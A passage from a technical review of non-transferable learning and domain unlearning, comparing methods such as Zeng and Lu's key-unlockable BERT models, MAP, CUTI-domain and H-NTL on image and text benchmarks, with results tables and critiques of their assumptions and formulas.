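MultiNLI, the sentence-pair benchmark described above, has three balanced classes, so chance accuracy is 33.3%. Zeng and Lu treat five of its genres (the magazine Slate, telephone conversations, government documents, travel writing and fiction) as domains, each with about 69,000 to 74,000 training pairs. They tested all 20 combinations of source and restricted genre, with three runs each.

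An ordinary model averaged 78.3% on the genre it was trained on and 75.0% on the others. After training with the three losses, the averages were 77.4% and 35.3%. The original method, which uses the restricted labels, reached 77.7% and 34.9%. Using the labels therefore improved each average by less than half a point, and many individual scores vary by more than that between runs. The restricted results ranged from 32.6% to 40.0%, and the largest drop on a source genre was on Slate, from 73.8% to 71.5%.

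The models failed in the same way as head 2. Zeng and Lu report that after training the model tends to give every restricted text the same label, and warn that it could look accurate on a restricted domain where that label is common.

Their tests on Amazon reviews gave similar results. With two classes, positive and negative, an ordinary model scored 84% to 94% on product types it had not trained on, and non-transferable training lowered this to 50.0% to 52.5%. For two pairs of product types, all three runs scored exactly 50.0%, the score a model would get on a balanced test by always giving the same answer. With three classes, accuracy fell from 55–68% to 33–35%.

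Zeng and Lu still needed restricted labels to choose which version of each model to keep, because they picked the one with the largest gap between source and restricted accuracy on validation data. This probably matters little, since restricted accuracy ended near chance in nearly every pair. An owner without restricted labels could instead choose a version by how often it gives the same answer on restricted texts, though that rule is untested.

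### What each loss contributes

The method needs both of its separation losses, the domain classifier and MMD. With only the domain classifier, average source accuracy was 76.6%, but average restricted accuracy was 43.1%, about ten points above chance. With only MMD, restricted accuracy was close to chance at 35.5%, but source accuracy was 74.0%, about three points lower than with both losses.

Zeng and Lu suggest that MMD widens the average gap between the domains but leaves the boundary blurred, and that the classifier sharpens it. One possible reason the classifier is weak on its own is that it can lower its loss by increasing its own weights, without moving the features. In the worked example, if it multiplied b by 30, it would be 95% sure of every text's domain while b was still 0.1 and −0.1. MMD depends only on the features, so increasing the classifier's weights doesn't change it.

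Kawamura, Goto and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, applied the same pair of losses to CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can recognise objects in photographs, paintings and clip art. They trained only a small set of added input vectors, using eight labelled samples per domain. They also added a loss that pushes the model to give every class equal probability on restricted images. This loss doesn't require knowing an image's class. The table shows accuracy when one domain is restricted on Office-Home, which has four domains and 65 classes, so chance accuracy is about 1.5%.

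| Separation losses | Accuracy on kept domains | Restricted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.6 | 56.0 |
| Domain classifier | 83.0 | 46.4 |
| MMD | 82.4 | 40.5 |
| Both | 77.9 | 35.7 |

MMD again contributed more than the classifier, and using both lowered accuracy on the restricted domain the most. But that accuracy stayed far above chance, unlike in the text experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that the text experiments retrained the whole BERT network on tens of thousands of examples.

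In *Open-Vocabulary Domain Unlearning*, Udupa, Harandi and colleagues (2026) argue that separation with MMD can move a domain's features as a block and leave their structure intact, as happened to feature a in the example. They ran the CLIP method on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Accuracy on restricted domains was still 72.5%, where chance is about 14%. They were testing a competing method and may not have found its best settings, but the result is a clear example of a model that separates the domains and still works on the restricted ones.

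They also found a problem that the usual tests don't detect. When training covered only a quarter of the 126 classes in Mini-DomainNet, another set of images in several styles, accuracy on the kept domains fell to 24.5%, against 81.5% when training covered all the classes. They argue that the shift between domains, measured on a few classes, also displaces the features of the other classes. Their own method reduced restricted accuracy on PACS to 38.4% and kept 95.6% on the other domains. However, it needs class labels for the restricted images, because it pushes each one towards source images of a different class.

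### A secret key that restores access

Zeng and Lu give members a secret key that can take two forms, and the owner builds either one into the model during training.

In the first form, the key is a sentence that the user puts in front of the text. The key used is "Here this a password key messages, Do not tell others", which is ungrammatical on purpose. Training uses three sets of texts: source, restricted, and restricted with the key. As before, the MMD term pushes the restricted texts without the key away from the source. It also pulls the keyed texts towards the source, with five times the weight. The domain classifier treats keyed texts as source texts. Their features become similar to source features, so the head can classify them without training on restricted labels. In effect, this is domain adaptation for keyed texts and the reverse for texts without the key.

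In the second form, the key is an adapter, a small network that members insert after BERT's first layer, where words become vectors. The adapter squeezes each vector from 768 numbers to 64, sets negative values to zero, expands the result to 768 numbers and adds it to the original vector. It has about 99,000 parameters, or 0.09% of BERT's total. An extra loss trains the model to classify source texts correctly after they pass through the adapter, so that the adapter changes their domain without damaging their meaning.

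The table shows average accuracy on MultiNLI in percent.

| Key | Source | Source with key | Restricted | Restricted with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 77.5 | 73.3 | 36.0 | 69.7 |
| Adapter | 77.7 | 77.9 | 36.1 | 74.4 |

An ordinary model scored 75.0% on the restricted genres, so the adapter restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, and the sentence restored all but about five points. The sentence also lowered accuracy on source texts by about four points, so members would do better to leave it off on those texts.

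Each form of the key depends heavily on one of the separation losses. Without MMD, the key sentence failed to unlock the model. Accuracy on restricted texts was 41.6% without the sentence and 40.8% with it. Zeng and Lu suspect that the domain classifier can spot the sentence easily without the features having to move much. Without the domain classifier, the adapter model never locked, and scored 64.4% on restricted texts with no key. The adapter changes its input very little at first, so texts with and without the key start out almost the same and MMD gives little guidance on how to separate them.

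The keys also show that the network retains the ability to read restricted texts. Someone without a key could try to train an adapter, for example by matching the features of restricted texts to those of source texts. Zeng and Lu did not test this, and the survey by Hong and colleagues lists their method among those whose designers tested no attack by further training.

Researchers have since tried keys on larger models. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes earlier work that trained language models to reveal guarded knowledge only when the prompt contains a password. It proposes instead a key that rearranges a small subset of the model's parameters. The public can download the weights and run them in their standard form, while authorised users apply the key to unlock the restricted abilities.

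### Unlabelled text in newer language models

A language model that writes text has no fixed classes, so its restricted data is usually plain text and the need for labels largely disappears. Most work on restricting these models is called unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) writes the task as one loss on the text to forget plus another on general text to retain, much like the general objective of non-transferable learning. The laborious step is now collecting the text to forget for each new subject, so the paper has a language model write that text in the style of a textbook.

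Some of these methods work on features, as Zeng and Lu do, but do more than separate them. Representation misdirection, which *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) describes, pulls the features of restricted text at a chosen layer towards a target that doesn't depend on the content. It also keeps the features of other text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. In the worked example, this would be like moving every restricted text to the same point, (0, −3). No head could then tell the classes apart, whereas feature a survived in the table.

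*Compositional Concepts Erasing* (2026) replaces the fixed target with one that adapts to each restricted word. The method summarises ordinary text as 500 reference points and sets each word's target to a weighted average of the few nearest points. On the language model Zephyr-7B, it gave a better balance than earlier methods between keeping general ability and failing tests of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge.

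*Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses the method closest to a domain classifier. It treats the restricted and retained texts as two distributions over a model's internal representations, estimates how much more likely each text is under one distribution than under the other, and uses this ratio to find the most typical restricted texts. An ideal domain classifier would give the same ratio. If it was trained on equal amounts of restricted and retained text and gives a text a 90% probability of being restricted, that text is nine times as likely under the restricted distribution as under the retained one.

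### MAP: no source data and no restricted labels

An owner may no longer have the source data, for instance because privacy rules forbid keeping or sharing it. *MAP* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) uses only a trained image classifier and unlabelled images from the restricted domain. It relies on the classifier to make up for the missing source data and labels. A generator produces images that resemble the source data, and the original classifier's predictions on the restricted images serve as pseudo-labels.

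If the original model is confident about a restricted image, MAP uses its prediction as the pseudo-label. If not, MAP averages the model's predictions over several altered copies of the image. Pseudo-labels are mostly correct when the model performs well on the restricted domain, which is when the owner most needs them because there is more accuracy to remove. For example, a model trained on MNIST classifies 96.3% of USPS digits correctly.

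MAP then changes the network only by deleting parameters. It freezes every weight and learns a mask, a list of ones and zeros that decides which weights stay and which become zero. The loss has the familiar form:

(KL divergence from the original model's answers on generated source images) − min(β, λ × KL loss against the pseudo-labels on restricted images),

with λ = 0.1 and β = 1.0. The first part keeps the pruned model close to the original on source-like images, and the second raises its error on the restricted ones. The owner has to release the pruned network itself, because anyone who had the full weights and a separate mask could simply ignore the mask.

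This approach assumes that a trained network contains weights that matter only for particular domains. Peng and colleagues first tested it on four datasets of digits, with real, labelled data from both domains. The mask lowered accuracy on the restricted domain by 51.6 points on average and raised accuracy on the source domain by 0.3. The original method of Wang, Xu and colleagues lowered them by 51.7 and 1.0 points. So a suitable subnetwork exists, at least for digits, though this doesn't prove that the deleted weights served only the restricted domain.

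Without source data or labels, the results are much weaker. Averaged over the 12 pairs, restricted accuracy fell from 63.8% to 41.1%, and source accuracy fell from 96.8% to 88.2%. With the same generated data, the original method lowered restricted accuracy to 20.3%, but it also lowered source accuracy to 30.3%. Using a mask instead of changing every weight seems to limit the damage from training on imperfect images.

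MAP barely worked on some pairs, which the averages don't show. The MNIST-M model still classified 93.3% of MNIST digits correctly, down from 97.6%, whereas the original method scored 11.3% on this pair when Peng and colleagues ran it with real labelled data. The model probably uses largely the same weights to recognise digits on cluttered and plain backgrounds, so the mask cannot remove its ability on plain backgrounds while keeping its ability on cluttered ones. Poor pseudo-labels cannot be the reason, since nearly 98% of the model's guesses on MNIST were correct.

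Peng and colleagues judge methods by the relative loss of source accuracy divided by the relative loss of restricted accuracy, where lower is better. MAP scored 0.24 and the original method 1.01. The ratio penalises methods that reduce accuracy on every domain, but it can give a good score to a method that lowers restricted accuracy only a little. In their test without real data, the best score for any source domain was 0.03, for a model trained on USPS. That model's average accuracy on the other three digit sets fell only from 52.7% to 43.9%.

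## What does a compact isolation domain add?

Pushing two sets of features apart doesn't guarantee that a model fails on one of them, as the CLIP experiments on PACS showed. In *Model Barrier*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) replace the distance term with additional training data. They generate artificial features from restricted images that are meant to resemble the source domain, and train the model to fail on both these features and the restricted images. They call the artificial features a compact un-transferable isolation domain, or CUTI-domain. The owner needs labelled images from both domains, as in the original method of Wang, Xu and colleagues, though a variant covers domains the owner has never seen.

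### Content and style

The method relies on a distinction between content features and style features. Content features describe what a picture shows, such as the strokes that make a digit a 7, while style features describe how it looks, including its texture, colours and background. Wang and colleagues assume that the source and restricted domains share their content and that each has its own style. MNIST and MNIST-M fit this assumption well, since they contain the same digits on different backgrounds.

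An ordinary classifier transfers from the source domain to the other domain because it relies on content the two share. The isolation domain is supposed to make the classifier's answers also depend on the source domain's private style, so that it fails on pictures without that style.

### The complaint about MMD

Wang and colleagues object that MMD ignores outliers and class labels, and so leaves a loose boundary between the domains.

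The single-kernel MMD from the original paper illustrates the point about outliers. Suppose every source image has the feature value 0, nine out of ten restricted images have the value 3, and the tenth has 0.1. MMD is then about 1.62, compared with 2.00 if all ten had the value 3. Training has already reached 81% of the maximum MMD, yet one restricted image in ten has nearly the same feature value as the source images. The earlier example of the "3" and "8" illustrates the point about classes.

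But the loss that remains without MMD has a similar weakness with outliers. Training raises −log p on restricted images, and the gradient at the correct class's logit has size 1 − p. That is 0.99 when the model gives the correct class a 1% probability, and 0.01 when it gives 99%. Training therefore has the least effect on the restricted images that the model still classifies correctly and confidently. If CUTI-domain produces a tighter boundary, the generated features must be the reason.

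### How the generator works

At each layer of an image network, the features form a stack of grids called channels. Each channel measures how strongly one pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, appears at each position in the picture. A channel's style statistics are its mean and standard deviation over all positions. They show how strongly the pattern appears on average and how much that varies, but not where it appears.

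The isolation features keep the content of a restricted image. At each layer, the generator changes their style in three steps:

1. It computes the mean and spread of every channel for a source image.
2. It passes these means and spreads through 1×1 convolutions. For a list of channel statistics, a 1×1 convolution is a weighted sum across the channels, with weights that the network learns.
3. It multiplies each channel of the isolation features by the resulting spread and adds the resulting mean.

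The output goes on to the next layer, where the generator repeats the steps with that layer's statistics.

In a one-channel example where the convolutions leave their inputs unchanged, the isolation features are 1 and 3, and the source channel has mean 4 and spread 2. The printed formula gives 2 × 1 + 4 = 6 and 2 × 3 + 4 = 10.

Ordinary style transfer, which redraws one picture in the look of another, has an extra first step that removes the channel's own style. It subtracts the channel's mean (2) and divides by its spread (1), which turns 1 and 3 into −1 and 1. Scaling and shifting these values then gives 2 and 6.

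| | Values | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation features at the start | 1, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Source channel | | 4 | 2 |
| After the printed formula | 6, 10 | 8 | 2 |
| After ordinary style transfer | 2, 6 | 4 | 2 |

Ordinary style transfer normalises the features first, so it reproduces the source mean and spread exactly. The printed formula skips that step. Here it moves the mean from 2 points below the source to 4 points above it, which is further away, and the spread matches only because it started at 1. In general, if the isolation features have mean m and spread s, the formula gives them mean 2m + 4 and spread 2s in this channel, which match the source only if m is 0 and s is 1.

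The overshoot is probably common, because networks such as VGG set negative values to zero after each layer. The mean of any active channel is therefore positive, and the formula puts it above the source mean. The overshoot can also build up across layers. If the next layer passed 6 and 10 on unchanged and had the same source statistics, applying the formula again would give 16 and 24.

The convolutions could learn to correct some of this overshoot, but only on average, because its size depends on the mean of the isolation features and the convolutions receive only the source statistics. The training loss also doesn't reward matching the source style, only wrong answers on the isolation features.

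The printed equation therefore doesn't support the claim that the isolation domain takes on the source style. An implementation that normalises the features first would fit the claim better, but a perfect match would cause a different problem. If the two domains share their content, and if mean and spread captured everything about style, the isolation features would be indistinguishable from source features. Training would then push the model towards both right and wrong answers on the same inputs, and source accuracy would suffer. A useful isolation domain has to be close to the source domain without coinciding with it, and the formula has no parameter to control how close.

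### The loss

Training alternates between two objectives from one epoch to the next. Leaving out weights, they are

L_S − L_I in one epoch and L_S − L_A in the next.

L_S and L_A are the average KL losses on source and restricted images, as before, and L_I is the same loss on isolation features. The text and the algorithm in *Model Barrier* differ on which epochs use the generator, but this should matter little as long as epochs with and without it alternate. Over a pair of epochs, the model trains on the source loss twice and on each of the other two losses once, which roughly minimises L_S − ½ (L_I + L_A). Without L_I, this is the general objective of non-transferable learning.

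L_I also works against the explanation in terms of style. Suppose a model learned to answer correctly whenever a picture has the source style and to fail otherwise. It would fail on restricted images, as intended. But if the isolation features had the source style, the model would classify them correctly too, and training would push it away from that solution. Training on L_I instead favours a model that rejects anything not quite like the source data.

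Such a model might also reject slightly altered source images. In their 2025 survey, Hong and colleagues report that both the original method and CUTI-domain generalise much worse to slightly perturbed source images. An owner whose authorised users have different cameras or scanners should test for this, since accuracy on clean source images doesn't measure it.

### Results on digits

The code that Wang and colleagues released covers four digit sets, MNIST, USPS, SVHN and MNIST-M, which give 12 pairs of source and restricted domains. On average, CUTI-domain lowered accuracy by 55.9 points on the restricted domain and 0.13 points on the source domain. The original method lowered it by 46.5 points on the restricted domain and 1.30 points on the source domain.

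The 9.4-point lead on restricted data means little. The 46.5 and 1.30 are the same averages that the original paper's table gives for these four sets. In that table, ordinary models averaged 58.4% on the restricted digits, so a fall to chance would have been 48.4 points, and the original method had already achieved 46.5 of them. The 55.9-point drop is larger than a fall to chance from that starting accuracy. Either the ordinary models in the newer experiments transferred better to the restricted digits, so there was more accuracy to remove, or the protected models scored below chance, and neither would make the restricted domain better protected.

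The smaller loss of source accuracy is a more useful result. On a test set of 1,000 images, CUTI-domain makes about one extra mistake, while the original method makes 13. The later survey also found a smaller source loss for CUTI-domain on digits, 0.8 points against 2.1 for the original method. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator, because CUTI-domain adds the isolation features and removes MMD at the same time. Removing MMD may account for some of the gain, because MMD competes with the source loss for the same features.

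Wang and colleagues also tried the method with different backbones (the networks that extract features) and describe it as a plug-and-play module. That description is plausible because the generator needs only a mean and a spread for each channel, and nearly every image network has channels.

### CUPI-Domain: pyramid features and memory banks

CUPI-Domain, the 2024 successor, keeps the idea of an isolation domain and adds two main parts. The first is pyramid features, which come from several depths of the network. Early layers have fine grids that record edges and textures, and later layers have coarse grids that record larger shapes. Features from several levels describe a domain's style more fully than features from a single level.

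The second part is a set of memory banks that store labelled pyramid features from each domain and update them during training. They provide stable averages for each class and for the style of each class, which a single training batch often can't. In a batch of 32 images drawn evenly from 65 classes, about 61% of the classes don't appear at all, and most of the others appear once. Two further losses widen the gap between the domains, one in their style and one in the features that distinguish classes.

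This addresses the complaint about classes more directly than CUTI-domain does, because the channel statistics in the CUTI generator ignore class labels, as MMD does. But the extra parts have not made the method reliable on data with many classes. In the survey's common test, CUPI-Domain reduced source accuracy on Office-Home from 66.4% to 11.6%.

### H-NTL: learning what counts as style

Both isolation-domain methods define style in advance as channel statistics. H-NTL (Hong et al., 2024) instead learns the split between content and style from the data. It assumes that content determines a picture's label, style determines its domain, and the two together determine the picture. Content and style may also be correlated, as when camels usually appear in deserts.

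Training has two stages. In the first, Hong and colleagues train a helper network on labelled images from both domains. One encoder turns a picture x into a content vector c, and another turns it into a style vector s, each with 256 numbers. The helper network maximises

log p(y | c) + log p(d | s) + log p(x | c, s) − KL_c − KL_s.

The first term rewards predicting the class y from the content vector, the second rewards predicting the domain d from the style vector, and the third rewards reconstructing the image from both vectors. KL_c and KL_s measure how far each vector's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information the vectors can hold.

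In the second stage, they freeze the helper network and use it to teach the model that the owner will release. Let f(x) be the released model's class scores, and let g be the layer of the helper network that turns a content vector into class scores. The released model minimises

‖f(source image) − g(its content vector)‖² + λ ‖f(restricted image) − g(its style vector)‖².

On source images, the model copies the correct class scores that g computes from the content vector. On restricted images, it copies the scores that g computes from a style vector. The two vectors have the same length, so g can process either, but g was not trained on style vectors, so its scores for them should have little to do with the class.

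Both parts of this loss have a target that the model can reach, so training needs no caps to keep it stable. Hong and colleagues used λ = 1 throughout. When they varied it from 0.0001 to 10, very small values left accuracy on restricted data high, and very large ones reduced accuracy on source data.

An ablation removed each part in turn, with CIFAR10 as the source domain and STL10 as the restricted one. With both parts, the model scored 87.6% on CIFAR10 and 9.6% on STL10. Without the style part it scored 87.9% and 72.4%, and without the content part both scores were near 10%. An ordinary model trained on CIFAR10 alone scored 86.6% and 67.6%. The version without the style part scored higher than the ordinary model on both domains, probably because the helper network had also learned from labelled STL10 images. This may also be why H-NTL sometimes matches or exceeds ordinary training's accuracy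 on the source domain.

The method requires extra training. The two encoders have the same backbone as the released model, and Hong and colleagues train the helper network for 20 epochs and then the released model for 30. The released model is no larger or slower than usual.

### A test with coloured digits

Hong and colleagues ran a small experiment to show why the split matters. The source domain was the 0s and 1s from MNIST, with every 0 colored red and every 1 colored green. The restricted domain was the 0s and 1s from USPS in their usual form. They trained on 400 images from each domain and tested on 200.

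The original method and H-NTL both scored 100% on the coloured digits and about 51% on USPS, where chance is 50%. With the MNIST test digits recoloured white, H-NTL still scored 97.2%, but the original method fell to 49.2% because it had learned to classify by colour and ignore shape.

H-NTL could avoid this because its content encoder has to predict the class in both domains. Colour does not predict the class in USPS, so the encoder had to use shape. The advantage therefore depends on labelled restricted data. If the USPS digits had followed the same colour code, colour would have predicted the class in both domains, and training would not have led the helper network to treat it as style.

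### The independence assumption

H-NTL works only if style is a weak predictor of class in the restricted domain. Hong and colleagues state this as an assumption, and they don't assume it for the source domain.

In their example of the wildlife park and the zoo, if the zoo keeps nine out of ten camels on sand and nine out of ten sheep on grass, a model that follows style on zoo pictures will answer based on whether the ground is sand or grass. It gets 90% right if it always links sand with camels. If it always links sand with sheep, it gets 10% right, but a user can swap the two answers and get 90% right.

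Hong and colleagues write that in the real world "such assumptions are always satisfied", and say that restricted accuracy always fell to chance in their experiments. But H-NTL scored 28.1% on STL10 with 32×32-pixel images, where random guessing would score 10%. Even a fall to chance is weak evidence, because a model with ten classes could score 10% by consistently giving each class its own label, with only one label correct, and its answers would still identify every class.

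They also tested the split directly on CIFAR10 and STL10. The content vector gave the right class for 64% to 93% of images, depending on the class, and the style vector gave the right domain at least 99.9% of the time. When they fed the style vector to the class predictor, it chose each of the ten classes between 6% and 16% of the time.

But this predictor was trained on content vectors, so it would probably give scattered answers even if the style vectors held complete class information in a different arrangement. Training a new predictor on the style vectors would be a fairer test. Nothing in the first-stage objective removes class information from the style vectors except the general limit on how much they can hold, and the reconstruction term rewards keeping anything that helps reconstruct the image.

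Like the original KL loss, the second stage matches only the class scores, so the features could still encode the class while the head does not use it. The researchers' plots of the features show no visible grouping by class in the restricted domain. This is encouraging, but a two-dimensional plot of high-dimensional features can miss structure that a new head would find.

### Results against two simpler methods

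Hong and colleagues compared H-NTL with the original method, which they ran with its released code and settings. They also designed a simple alternative that adds one class to the network and trains the network to assign every restricted image to that class. This alternative needs no class labels for the restricted images. Each table cell gives percent accuracy on the source domain, then on the restricted domain.

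| Source, restricted | Ordinary | Original method | Extra class | H-NTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M, MNIST | 94.3 / 97.5 | 88.3 / 8.5 | 92.8 / 9.5 | 93.1 / 9.9 |
| SYN-D, MNIST | 98.2 / 55.3 | 89.5 / 9.2 | 97.1 / 12.6 | 97.1 / 11.0 |
| CIFAR10, STL10 (32×32 pixels) | 81.1 / 61.6 | 79.8 / 49.6 | 81.3 / 50.2 | 80.6 / 28.1 |
| CIFAR10, STL10 (64×64 pixels) | 86.6 / 67.6 | 86.5 / 9.9 | 85.8 / 22.0 | 87.6 / 9.6 |
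| VisDA synthetic, real (64×64) | 93.4 / 35.6 | 93.3 / 8.5 | 94.2 / 7.9 | 94.6 / 8.2 |
| Office-Home products, clip art (64×64) | 75.6 / 31.6 | 74.1 / 22.3 | 72.2 / 6.6 | 76.4 / 6.7 |

H-NTL has the best overall record. It is the only one of the three methods that keeps source accuracy within about a point of ordinary training in every row and gets restricted accuracy close to chance in all but one. Its clearest gains over the original method are higher source accuracy on digits and lower restricted accuracy on Office-Home. The digit gains may be partly due to a weak run of the original method, which lost 6 points on MNIST-M here, compared with the 2.1 that Wang, Xu and colleagues reported.

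The extra class does surprisingly well for such a simple method. On digits and VisDA it is within two points of H-NTL on both domains, so H-NTL's split between content and style adds little there. H-NTL is clearly ahead on CIFAR10 and STL10, and keeps four more points of source accuracy on Office-Home.

### When style doesn't separate the domains

The weakest result in the table is for CIFAR10 and STL10 at 32×32 pixels, where H-NTL left 28.1% accuracy on the restricted domain and the other two methods left about 50%. At 64×64 pixels, H-NTL and the original method both reduced that accuracy to chance.

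The likely reason is the original size of the images. CIFAR10 images are 32 pixels wide and STL10 images are 96. Shrunk to 32 pixels, an STL10 photograph of a horse looks much like a CIFAR10 one. At 64 pixels, the enlarged CIFAR10 images are blurry while the STL10 images are still sharp, so the network can easily tell the domains apart. If the models rely on this difference, they fail on STL10 because its images are sharper, and a user could recover some accuracy by blurring the images first.

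Faint patches cause a similar problem. Hong and colleagues used STL10 images as the source domain and patched copies of them as the restricted domain. With a patch value of 60, H-NTL scored 9.0% on the patched images and the extra-class method scored 15.9%. With a value of 20, the scores rose to 16.7% and 53.4%. But on CIFAR10, both methods were near chance even with the faintest patch.

Methods that define style by channel statistics can also miss differences in spatial arrangement, because the statistics ignore position. A channel with the values 2, 2, 6, 6 along a row and one with 2, 6, 2, 6 both have mean 4 and standard deviation 2, although the first has wide stripes and the second narrow ones. The statistics of other channels may still differ between the two pictures.

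All of these methods also assume that the domains the owner wants to separate differ in style. The recommendation system that should work for adults and not for teenagers is a harder case, because the two groups may differ mainly in what they choose. That is a difference in content, so a method that treats content as shared would have little to separate them by.

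## Can synthetic images stand in for restricted data?

Nearly all the methods described so far train on samples from the restricted domain, but an owner in the source-only setting has no such samples. A company that sells a classifier for one kind of digit image may want it to fail on every other kind, including kinds nobody has collected yet.

The usual approach is to make substitute images from the source data, treat them as the restricted domain, and train with one of the earlier methods. The substitutes should keep the content of the source images, so that a 7 is still a 7, but have a different style. Researchers have made them with generator networks, random style transfer and ordinary image editing.

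### When failure carries over to real data

The model's owner hopes that a model that fails just outside the source domain will also fail further away. Suppose style consists only of brightness and stroke thickness, both of which are 0 for source images. The owner makes synthetic images with brightness 0.2 and 0.5, and the model learns to fail whenever brightness is above 0.1.

| Real domain | Brightness | Thickness | Result |
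|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter digits | 3 | 0 | Fails |
| Darker digits | −3 | 0 | Works |
| Thicker digits | 0 | 3 | Works |

The model fails on the brighter digits, although it never trained on any that bright, because the rule it learned also covers changes larger than those in training. It still works on the darker and thicker digits because nothing in training taught it to reject them. The synthetic images therefore have to vary in every way that real domains differ from the source, and in both directions, such as brighter and darker.

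The failure also has to depend on style, not on how the owner made the images. Generator networks often leave faint regular patterns in their output, and a model could satisfy the training loss by failing whenever it detects such a pattern. It would then still work on real images from other domains. The owner can't detect this problem from accuracy on the synthetic images, and has no real images from other domains to test on.

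### Generating neighbours of the source domain

Wang, Xu and colleagues make their substitute images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. As both improve, the generated images come to resemble the real ones.

Their generator also receives a class label, so the owner can request a particular digit. Their discriminator has one feature extractor and two heads. One head scores whether an image is real, and the other predicts its class. Training combines three updates:

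1. The discriminator learns to score source images as 1 and generated images as 0, and to classify the source images correctly.
2. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator scores as 1.
3. Both networks learn together to make the class head's answer for a generated image match the label that the generator received.

Without the last update, the generator could make a realistic 3 when the owner had asked for a 7.

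At this point the generator imitates the source domain, so its images are no use as restricted data. The researchers then freeze the discriminator and train the generator further to minimise

−min(d, MMD) + class loss.

MMD here is the distance between the discriminator's features for source images and for generated ones. The first term pushes the generated images away from the source until MMD reaches d, beyond which there is no further gain. The class loss is the usual −log p for the requested class, computed with the frozen class head. This loss keeps the generator from reaching d by producing noise.

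The researchers use five values of d, from 0.1 to 0.5. These are small distances, since the largest possible MMD with the single printed kernel is 2. With that kernel, if every source image had the feature value 0 and every generated image had the same other value, that value would be about 0.23 at an MMD of 0.1 and about 0.54 at an MMD of 0.5. The method therefore relies on the model also failing well beyond the images it trained on.

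The class loss is also only as reliable as the class head, because a generator trained against a frozen network can find images that the network classifies as a 7 but that a person would not recognise. Training a model to fail on those images would do little to make it fail on real 7s in another style.

### Four directions

Gradient descent takes the steepest route, so all five distances might change the images in the same way, as in the brightness example. To get more variety, Wang, Xu and colleagues copy the trained GAN once for each of four directions and divide the generator into four equal parts. For the first direction they freeze the first part and train the rest, for the second they freeze the first two parts, and so on. Five distances and four directions give 20 synthetic domains.

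The directions are not independent. The generator for the second direction can change only a subset of the parameters that the first can, so the first could also have learned to produce anything the second does. Freezing parts of the generator changes how it moves away from the source, but does not make it cover a new kind of change. Read literally, the procedure freezes all four parts for the fourth direction, so that generator could not change and would go on imitating the source. The implementation presumably leaves some layers free.

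The generator takes each image's label as input, so the owner knows the label of every generated image. The 20 synthetic domains can therefore replace the restricted data in the labelled method's loss, with no other changes. If the usual 8,000 restricted images are split evenly, each synthetic domain gets about 400.

### Results with generated images

The table shows percent accuracy, first after ordinary training and then after source-only training. Columns are training domains and rows are test domains.

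| Tested on | Trained on MNIST | Trained on USPS | Trained on SVHN | Trained on MNIST-M | Trained on SYN-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9 → 98.9 | 84.7 → 6.7 | 52.0 → 12.3 | 97.0 → 14.7 | 60.4 → 39.2 |
| USPS | 86.4 → 13.8 | 99.8 → 98.9 | 69.0 → 8.9 | 80.0 → 7.8 | 74.6 → 9.5 |
| SVHN | 33.3 → 20.8 | 26.8 → 6.0 | 89.5 → 88.0 | 47.8 → 7.8 | 37.8 → 11.4 |
| MNIST-M | 57.4 → 13.4 | 31.5 → 10.1 | 34.7 → 11.3 | 91.3 → 89.1 | 35.0 → 20.7 |
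| SYN-D | 35.7 → 11.0 | 37.5 → 8.6 | 55.1 → 12.7 | 45.5 → 20.1 | 97.2 → 96.9 |

Averaged over the 20 pairs, training with synthetic images cut accuracy on the restricted domain from 54.1% to 13.3%, almost as low as the 11.0% reached with real restricted images. Accuracy on the source domain fell by about one point, which is no worse than with real restricted data.

The restriction was weaker than average for some pairs. The SYN-D model still read 39.2% of MNIST digits correctly, down from 60.4%, whereas training on real MNIST images had lowered the figure to 10.7%. The result varied by only about one point between runs. Accuracy stayed at about 20% for three other pairs. An owner with only SYN-D images could not have found out that MNIST was an exception.

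On VisDA, a VGG-19 network trained on the synthetic pictures kept 92.4% accuracy on them and scored 11.3% on the real photographs, where an ordinary model scored 45.2%. But the result depends on the two weights in the loss. When the researchers varied them, accuracy on the real photographs ranged from 14.4% to 32.5%, with 14.6% at the default settings. When they trained on the real photographs and varied the weight α, that accuracy stayed between 8.7% and 11.3%. Tuning these weights requires restricted data, so an owner who has only source data must rely on the default values, which may not suit a new dataset.

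### Random styles

In *Model Barrier*, Wang, Wang and colleagues object that the GAN's directions are fixed in advance and miss some kinds of change. They add images made by adaptive instance normalisation, the ordinary style transfer described earlier, using Gaussian noise to randomise the styles. For example, if a channel's normalised content values are −1 and 1, a random style with mean 5 and spread 0.5 turns them into 4.5 and 5.5, and one with mean 2 and spread 3 turns them into −1 and 5.

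They mix these images with the GAN's images and use the mixture in place of restricted images in the isolation-domain method. The table omits models trained on USPS, one of the four digit sets, because their published row has misprinted cells.

| Tested on | Trained on MNIST | Trained on SVHN | Trained on MNIST-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 → 98.8 | 66.7 → 11.9 | 98.4 → 19.6 |
| USPS | 98.0 → 6.7 | 70.5 → 14.3 | 88.4 → 6.8 |
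| SVHN | 38.2 → 6.7 | 91.2 → 88.7 | 46.3 → 9.5 |
| MNIST-M | 67.8 → 13.1 | 34.6 → 13.6 | 95.4 → 95.1 |

Restricted accuracy averaged 11.4% over the nine pairs. When Wang, Wang and colleagues ran the original source-only method on the same three source domains, restricted accuracy fell by 2.3 points less on average, and source accuracy fell by 2.0 points instead of 1.1.

The gains are small, and they may not come from the random styles, because the new method also adds the isolation domain and drops the MMD term. The experiments don't include SYN-D, the source domain on which the original method did worst. On VisDA, which has more complex images, the researchers report only a slight advantage over the original method.

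### Editing the source images

H-NTL, the method that learns its own split between content and style, makes its substitutes with standard image edits instead of a generator. Hong and colleagues start with 15 edits. Some change colour and contrast, such as inverting the pixels or adjusting the brightness. Others move or distort the picture, such as rotating, shearing or shifting it. They pick ten at random and apply one of these to each source image in every epoch. The edited images serve as the restricted domain in both stages of training.

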